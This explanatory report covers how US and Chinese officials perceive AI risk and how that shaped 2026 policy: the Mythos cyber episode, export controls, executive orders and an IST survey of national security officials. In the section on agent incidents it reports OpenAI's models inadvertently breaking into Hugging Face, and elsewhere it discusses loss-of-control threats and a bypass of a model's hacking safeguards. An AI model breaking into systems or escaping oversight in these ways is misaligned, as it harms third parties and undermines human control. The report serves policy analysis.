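# How policymakers and the public perceive AI risk, and how this shapes great-power AI strategy

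## Who decides AI strategy, and what perception and opinion mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) strategy is a government's choices about how fast the technology should advance at home, what its developers must do to keep it safe, what to withhold from rival states and what to agree with them. The United States and China matter most because companies in those two countries build nearly all of the most capable systems, known as frontier models. A small number of people in each capital make the important choices. Hardly any of them could inspect a model themselves, so they rely on briefings, company executives, scientists they trust and the news. Their policies depend on what they believe about AI and the other country, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

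Public opinion means the views of ordinary citizens, which pollsters measure. Elite opinion means the views of people with unusual influence on policy, such as officials, legislators, scientists, executives, religious leaders and commentators. With officials, it also matters whether the evidence concerns what they say, believe or do, because a minister can warn of catastrophe without believing in it, or believe in it and do nothing.

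### Three dangers under one name

Officials use "AI risk" for at least three different worries. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for instance when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people cannot reliably correct or stop. Falling behind means that a rival state gets more capable AI and turns it into military or economic power.

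Misuse calls for stronger security and law enforcement, and Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, consists mostly of such measures. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to harden government networks, sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who hack with AI. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

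None of that would help much if the AI system itself were the problem. In June 2026 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, told a business forum in Dalian that the risk of "technological runaway" had become more pronounced, according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026). A government that worried most about this risk would test its own developers' systems for signs of escaping control and hold back the ones that failed, even if that slowed its national programme.

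The risk of falling behind a rival instead favours speed. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the White House task force on AI, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the president had instructed them not to bottleneck innovation, and that "we need to win". Concern about falling behind leads to light rules at home and limits on what the rival can buy, such as the controls on advanced chips that Washington imposed in October 2022.

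The same measure can therefore reduce one danger and worsen another. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of Trump's June order asked for 90 days of access to new models. A longer access period gives government testers more time to find out what a hacker could do with a model, but it also delays an American product while foreign competitors carry on.

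Arguments over whether to race or hold back on AI rest on a factual disagreement about whether people can control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same pace of progress but think people will lose control of what they build. Winning the race is therefore worth something only if operators can keep control, in which case coming second would be a disaster. The "replacement doctrine" covers people who expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power, and who worry about unemployment, manipulation and concentrated wealth. Many experts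 hedge between these views. Because all three camps see dangers in AI, an official who says only that it is dangerous reveals very little about which policy they would support.

### Terms from political science

Threat perception is a decision-maker's judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is, which may differ from the actual danger. The classic study is Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which applied cognitive psychology to political decisions and tested the results on historical cases. One common error he identified, according to The Cove's *Book Review*, is overestimating one's own influence on what other decision-makers do. Suppose an American analyst sees a huge new Chinese data centre and reports a military project, when a shopping company built it to recommend shoes. Washington would base its response on the report, even though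 the report is wrong.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off. The idea goes back to John Herz, who wrote in 1950 (quoted in E-International Relations) that each state sees its own measures as defensive and those of others as potentially threatening. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* gave the idea its best-known form in 1978. It argued that because no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, cooperation that benefits a state if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. For example, Washington might block chip sales to keep chips from the Chinese military. Beijing might see this as an attempt to hold the whole country down and spend heavily on making its own chips, which Washington would then take as proof that the block was needed. This can happen even if neither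 side wants a race, though the strength of the pressure to race depends on what each side expects to gain or lose.

An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or party that people use to form an opinion on a matter they know little about. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) uses such cues to explain public opinion in general. For example, a voter who has never thought about AI testing might hear a president of her own party dismiss it, then tell a pollster a week later that she opposes it. Elite cues make it hard to show that governments follow the public, because a poll may match a policy only because people took their opinions from the leaders who support it.

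An epistemic community is a network of experts with shared knowledge and policy aims whose advice governments use when they are uncertain. Peter Haas gave the term its current meaning in a 1992 article, and one of his cases was the scientists who helped bring about the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Diplomats could not judge the chemistry themselves, so they relied on the scientists, who largely agreed. Given the doctrines above, it is doubtful that AI researchers agree enough to play a similar role.

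Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities, as distinct from which side they take. If a man tells pollsters he wants strict AI rules but votes based on food prices, his vote gives candidates no reason to write those rules.

### Who decides in Washington

The president makes the final decisions within the executive branch and has mostly acted through executive orders, which bind federal agencies but can be revoked by a successor. On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Since September the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is much broader than the term's usual meaning.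 Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days to do its work.

White House staff decide much of what reaches the president, and they come and go quickly. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, as having been the "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. Trump announced on 6 November that she was moving to another role, and by late that month Stephen Miller held her old job. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Clayton had meanwhile become acting national cyber director in addition to his intelligence and AI posts. He intends to stay only until the Senate confirms a successor. Because so few people hold so many posts,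 one person's view of the danger can matter a lot, and because they change so quickly, evidence about what the White House thought in June may describe people who had left by December.

The Treasury has an unexpectedly large role for a finance ministry. Fears that AI-assisted attacks could stop banks from sending money helped draw Bessent into AI policy (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). The June order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws and gave it a say in designing the voluntary model tests. Bessent has also led the AI talks with China. The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, is involved through the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to fall under the order's voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department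 manages the model reviews and can restrict exports.

These officials disagree. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition.

Congress can pass laws that bind companies and outlast a president, which an executive order cannot do. It also sets budgets, and the Senate confirms senior officials. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which gives the administration a reason to hurry its nominations.

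American firms build the models and know the most about them, so officials often have to ask the company that sells a model whether it is dangerous. The firms also brief officials on the dangers and lobby over the remedies. Under a voluntary accord that executives signed at the White House in September 2026, they do much of the policing as well.

### Who decides in Beijing

In China the Communist Party stands above the state. The General Secretary, Xi Jinping, and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee set the direction, partly through Party commissions. Sheehan described this system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs the science and technology commission. Sheehan warns that bureaucratic fights over authority are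 very hard to understand from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

Below the commissions, ministries and agencies write nearly all the actual rules:

| Body | Main part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces binding rules on AI; long concerned chiefly with political content, now also with cyberattacks and loss of control |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries, a role Beijing has never announced |
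| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where the science is going; funds major projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees industrial uses and much technical testing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Runs AI diplomacy, through its arms control department |

Foreigners can struggle to learn what Beijing thinks because, as Sheehan describes, the people with real power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to Americans, and those best placed to talk to them often don't have that power.

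Experts at state-linked universities and laboratories have access to China's leaders. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, an expert lectured and offered policy recommendations before Xi spoke, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Such a lecture does not prove that experts have influence, since the leadership decides whom to invite and on what subject.

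Chinese firms work under closer supervision than American ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's New National System* describes them as accepting Party oversight in exchange for privileged access to capital, contracts and state data. But Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, reject the common view that China's system is purely top-down, and at least one well-documented episode supports them.

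### Telling what moved a policy

That episode began in April 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The draft required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes. Baidu, a large technology company, lobbied quietly. The final rules of July 2023 were softer and included many of the scholars' suggestions.

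The experts probably shaped the wording of the second version, while the economy and the technology gap with the United States set its direction. The timing is consistent with expert influence, since the experts made their proposals between the two versions and specific suggestions of theirs appeared in the second. But the leadership had reasons to loosen control regardless of what scholars wrote. ChatGPT had just shown Chinese leaders that they were behind the United States, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023.

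Beliefs are harder to establish than sequences of events, because public statements may be moves in a negotiation. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported Ding's remarks on governing AI for all humanity. His audience included foreign executives, and he welcomed their support for a new AI organisation that China is promoting. He may have meant every word, but he was also promoting that organisation. In Washington, Bessent publicly dismissed warnings of human extinction as alarmist while privately encouraging some oversight. His dismissal came in an Axios interview relayed by 凤凰网's *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two positions are consistent, since he could fear for the payment system and still think talk of extinction is nonsense.

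Outsiders learn about private views mainly from leaks, whose sources have their own interests, and from anonymous surveys, such as one of national security professionals. Archives open decades later, and even then they may not show how those views affected decisions. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo observed that American analysts argued over Soviet military strength throughout the Cold War, but that scholars had done little to examine how much those calculations shaped decisions and how much they merely reflected them.

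Actions that set back officials' own goals are better evidence of what they believe than their statements, because it is easier to bluff with words alone. Within weeks of the June 2026 order that ruled out licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. The controls amounted to a licensing regime and led to the withdrawal of the company's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Taking leading American models off the market worked against the administration's goal of staying ahead of China, which suggests that somebody was seriously alarmed. But Axios also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was openly disdainful of Anthropic, and officials will sometimes set back their own goals to hurt a company they dislike.

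## How officials in Washington learn about AI dangers

Officials usually hear about a new model's dangers first from the company that built it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic discussed the "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" of its Claude Mythos Preview with US officials before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. These briefings give officials early warning and technical detail that nobody else has, but the company decides what to bring up. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the dangers they happen to hear about and developers escape rules on any they manage to conceal. If reporting a danger gets one company's model banned, the next company to find one may hesitate to report it.

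Companies also have money at stake. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as courting Wall Street while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. A firm gains if officials think its model is extraordinarily powerful but loses if they think nobody can control it, so its briefings may overstate the model's power and understate how hard it is to control.

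Officials may not get access to the model they need to check a company's claims. Anthropic first gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in important software. Later that month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, still had no access, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. The Federal Reserve was still asking for access in mid-July, three months after its then chair had helped warn the country's largest banks about Mythos. His successor, Kevin Warsh, told senators, "We are not the deciders as to who has access," according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

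Government testing gives officials evidence that does not come from the company selling the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and found it a "step up" over earlier models, with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The institute concluded that Mythos could exploit weakly defended systems, but left open how it would perform against well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

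A small office also can't test everything. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that CAISI has the resources, noting that developers recently released six models in three months. Politics can interfere too. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that CAISI staff had to take down a web page about new testing agreements days after publicising them, and that nobody told them why.

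Intelligence agencies can report on what hackers and rival states are doing, while American companies see only part of this activity. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-assisted attacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Outsiders can't see the evidence behind such statements, and that evidence may not be independent. The warning came eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, so an official who took it as confirmation of Anthropic's findings may have been hearing the same findings again.

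Officials find AI incidents harder to dismiss than forecasts because something has already gone wrong. But incidents come late, and officials often have only the developer's account of what happened. One dramatic case can also draw attention to the kind of harm it involved and away from other kinds.

Advisers and business contacts help officials decide which of these warnings to believe. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that most agencies sorely lack AI expertise, a gap that officials complain about in surveys, so a trusted adviser or contact can settle questions that officials can't judge themselves. That person may have investments or rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met Trump alone on 28 September 2026, a day before the president hosted the heads of the biggest AI companies for lunch (Barmann, 2026, *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch*). Officials who don't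 attend such meetings have no chance to correct what an executive says in them.

### The Mythos episode, April to June 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration treated talk of AI danger as an obstacle or a trick. Vance told a Paris summit that February that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to win favourable regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cited these remarks a year later. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that told developers to test their models for safety and share the results before release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, which became CAISI. As late as 20 March 2026, the White House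 published proposals for legislation that would have left companies largely free.

Anthropic was an unlikely company to change these officials' minds. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump responded by telling all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

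About a week before the Mythos announcement, Vance and Bessent questioned Amodei and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms by phone about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* described an April call, prompted by Mythos, that included Elon Musk. It reported that a White House briefing on the model had raised Vance's concern and that he told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." The two reports may describe different calls, but if CNBC's date is right, Vance was asking about AI security before the public had heard of Mythos.

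On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the Fed chair, Jerome Powell, met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Many bank leaders were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence was a sign of concern about the whole financial system, separate from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out", although Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision.

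Wiles and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles's job was to hear Amodei out and work out which of his claims were nonsense (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*). Both sides called the meeting productive. One government official was unconvinced, saying of Anthropic, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," and adding that it was working.

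By early May the administration was discussing an executive order under which the government might review new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs. Hassett went furthest in public, saying the White House was studying how future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration keeps medicines off the market until their makers prove them safe. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised the president, disagreed. He argued on Fox Business that the real issue was Chinese and other models, which would be capable of advanced hacking within about six months, so the country should secure its computers now. Wiles also played down Hassett's remark, and Hassett soon told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Both Sacks and Hassett accepted that AI hacking was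 dangerous, but only Hassett's remedy would have let the government hold back an American model. Preparations for Trump's summit in Beijing that month slowed work on the order further.

On 21 May, the White House called off a signing ceremony for Trump's AI executive order about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on planes. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run xAI and Meta, had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". One of Axios's sources said that Trump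 "just hates regulation". Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the most alarming models, had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Trump signed the order twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the May draft and found two notable changes (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The order cut the government's access period to 30 days, though some in industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the scheme must consult. The last-minute calls therefore shortened the wait for developers but left most of the plan unchanged.

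The export controls of 12 June began with a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards against hacking in Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that Anthropic had just released. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of every laboratory's best models. The next day the administration gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then imposed controls on Anthropic alone, although the company said that many openly available models shared the weakness. Officials also stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. By 21 June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (PYMNTS, *White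 House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat*, 2026), and at the end of the month the government lifted the restrictions on both companies.

### Whether Anthropic oversold the danger

Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful model, and some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. If they were right, officials had spent three months responding to marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an early sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

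In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the doubters had been looking at results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5.

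The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

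Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June, the day Jassy called Bessent, concluded that the danger was more than hype and that wide access to such models would force defenders to patch software much faster. The alarm in Washington was therefore roughly justified, but officials had raised it on much less evidence. In early April they had Anthropic's account and warnings from companies it had allowed to try the model. The British test results came a little later.

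### Why hacking moved officials when other warnings had not

Warnings that AI might escape human control had circulated in Washington for years, and the administration had mocked them. The claim that AI could hack software was easier to believe because people could check it. An engineer can reproduce a software flaw, and the vendor can patch it. The National Security Agency (NSA) was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The claim also followed from something officials already accepted. Sacks said Anthropic had a "Chicken Little routine", but that in this case the risk was "more on the real side", since models that write better code will also be better at finding and exploiting bugs.

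Having a remedy probably mattered as much as having proof of the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start to repair their software. An official could therefore accept the warning and still want American companies to race ahead, as Sacks did. Nobody could offer a similar remedy for loss of control, where the obvious precaution is to slow AI development.

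Of the other explanations for what moved the White House, the banks' exposure is the best supported. Banks had warned Bessent about payment systems including the Fed's Fedwire, which carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller reported that private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic. This explains why a finance minister led the response and why bankers were among the first people he called. But bankers had raised similar worries for years, so their exposure alone does not explain the timing. The worry became urgent only with the new model. In a letter to Bessent of 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics complained that the government had slashed the number of bank examiners and was weakening its powers to police unsafe cyber practices just as the threat grew.

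Some officials wanted to use Mythos themselves. The Treasury was seeking access a week after it warned the banks (Semafor), and one official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. This would explain the friendlier tone towards Anthropic after 17 April, but not the bank meeting, which did nothing to get the Treasury access to the model.

Concern about elections does not explain the record well. Voters were growing more negative about AI, and days before the cancelled ceremony the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him to make testing mandatory. Trump instead postponed even a voluntary scheme. The first steps in April were also private calls and meetings, which were unlikely to impress voters. Public hostility to AI may still have made it harder to drop the order altogether.

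Rivalry between offices explains the delays and the shape of the order better than it explains the alarm, because the officials were fighting over who should lead the response to a threat they already took seriously. Bessent thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*), while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios. Others fought over whether Commerce or the security agencies should test models. The Federal Register text looks like a compromise, since it gives three departments joint charge of the testing scheme and requires them to consult three other offices.

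### Agent incidents and the cryptography findings

In the Mythos episode, officials mainly feared what criminals and foreign states would do with a model. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without a criminal directing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after this and several other breaches, some government leaders renewed their calls for curbs on the technology. OpenAI acknowledged in late August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

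The incidents were a concrete example of loss of control, but there is little evidence that they changed senior officials' minds. In the spring, Bessent had told Americans to worry about AI-driven attacks on their bank accounts and described "a step change" in one model's power, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. At the start of October, after prominent people had called for a slowdown, he criticised "alarmism", though he also wanted safe development and more cooperation with China (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)). He was responding to general demands for regulation, so his remarks don't show what he thought of the Hugging Face breach. At most, they suggest that after a summer of incidents he was still much more willing to warn about bank hacking than about AI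 as a whole.

In December, officials again learned of a danger from the AI companies. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, but it says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms because the attacks did not affect any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

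The government had early notice of the flaws but still communicated unclearly. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed the discoveries and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice the same day called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a serious flaw may not be easy to exploit right away, but markets fell into confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that by 5 December the administration and the laboratories were coordinating their statements to calm people.

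The government can check a mathematical weakness more easily than most claims about AI, because the NSA employs cryptographers who can work through the argument themselves. But it could check only what the two companies chose to bring, since the June order would not have required either of them to report the findings. The companies also pointed out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". This gave officials a reason to hurry, because a laboratory abroad could find the same weaknesses and tell a different government.

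## What officials say about AI risk in surveys

Officials have less reason to posture in an anonymous survey than when talking to reporters or a rival government. Surveys are therefore some of the best evidence outsiders have of officials' private views, though few cover AI risk. The most detailed comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 people who work or have worked on American national security. They responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026, after the Mythos announcement but before OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

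### Who took part

IST invited 350 people whom its staff knew professionally or earlier participants had suggested, and paid $150 to those who finished. Of the 111 who finished, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government. Nearly half of this group had worked at the Defense Department, a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council, and 17 percent in or for Congress.

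The respondents were more involved with AI than typical officials. About 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current jobs. People who think AI is important were more likely to know IST's staff and to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this, but the report's foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias in either direction. Sample size cannot prevent this bias, because another thousand people invited from the same networks would probably have had the same slant. Even in a random sample of 111, chance could shift a result by about nine percentage points either way.

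The published figures also combine serving and former officials. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quoted a co-author of the report as saying that many participants were currently in government. However, the senior people IST's chief executive described at the same event were former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House directors. Former officials can say what they like, but they no longer see the latest intelligence or have to defend the president's policy. If the two groups disagree, the combined figures may not represent either group. There is also no sign that the few people who made the decisions during the Mythos episode took part.

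The survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. At the launch event, the institute's national security lead urged the government to start talking to China about AI in detail. Because the answers were confidential, the funding probably affected them less than it affected which questions IST asked and how it publicised the results.

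### Threats and timelines

Respondents picked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security from a list. Seventy-two percent chose adversarial misuse, which the questionnaire illustrated with AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51 percent, followed by security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems", both at 39 percent. Misuse came well ahead of loss of control, as it did in the White House's response to Mythos. Some of that lead may come from the breadth of the misuse category, which covers everything from engineered viruses to attacks on power stations. The order of the options may also have contributed, since it was the same for all respondents and people tend to favour options near the top of a list.

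Among the 42 specialists who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, 57 percent expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. Of the 25 who answered one on chemical and biological weapons, 70 percent thought AI was already increasing the risk of bioweapons development or would within three years.

Most respondents expected AI to advance quickly. IST asked when they expected "AGI-like" systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain. The median best guess was 2032, within the next presidential term. About 63 percent expected such systems by then and 80 percent by 2035. For AI that significantly surpasses people in every domain, the median was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never come.

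Each respondent also gave a date by which they saw a 10 percent chance of AGI-like systems and a date by which they saw a 90 percent chance. Seventeen people gave inconsistent dates, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their best guess. IST kept those respondents' best guesses and left out their other two dates. The inconsistencies suggest that some respondents were not used to thinking in probabilities, which is also a reason for caution about the estimates of catastrophe.

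### The chance of losing control

Respondents gave a median estimate of 33 percent for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters at both ends, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misreported its own result in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey. It stated that 33 percent of respondents expected the scenario to occur, when 33 percent was the median estimate of the scenario's probability. The survey's lead author went further at the launch, saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although at least half of them thought this less likely than not.

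The wording of the question may account for some of the spread in answers. The report describes AI "operating outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". The models that broke into Hugging Face arguably met the first description but not the second, because OpenAI regained control of them. A respondent thinking of such an episode could reasonably answer 75 percent and one thinking of a permanent takeover 10 percent, even if both expected the same future.

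Their other estimates suggest that many respondents did not have a permanent takeover in mind. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, typically between 1 and 5 percent, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. These figures are far below the 33 percent, so most respondents must have thought that people could lose control of an AI system without millions dying.

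Those surveyed doubted that anyone would be ready to respond. In the cybersecurity section, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits, and nearly half said this depended entirely on how the system was built. Respondents to the main survey split evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI-like systems arrived. Several wrote in comments that the government had no process for deciding what to do about such a sign.

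### Whether most respondents find the risk unacceptable

IST's best-known finding is that 61 percent of respondents rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents estimated the chance of 10 million deaths and said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Thirty-five percent set the acceptable limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or more, and 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name one.

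The press release described the 61 percent as "a majority of national security experts". However, only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions, so the figure represents 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for their estimate of the risk and for the most risk they would accept, so their estimate could be slightly below their limit. Only 25 people, or 45 percent of the 56, clearly put the risk above what they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nonetheless claim in a chart heading that most experts do.

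The two questions also concern slightly different risks. The estimate covers a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI, while the limit is the risk a respondent would accept for the sake of AI leadership. Suppose a retired general puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, mainly because she expects Chinese developers to be careless, and would accept no more than 1 percent for the sake of American leadership. IST would count her among the 61 percent, though she may well believe that slowing American companies would make the danger worse.

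### Speed, safety and international measures

When IST asked directly about the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent of respondents chose "balanced", 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the gap between safety and speed amounts to about three people. Strong preferences were more lopsided, with 12 percent strongly prioritising safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritising speed.

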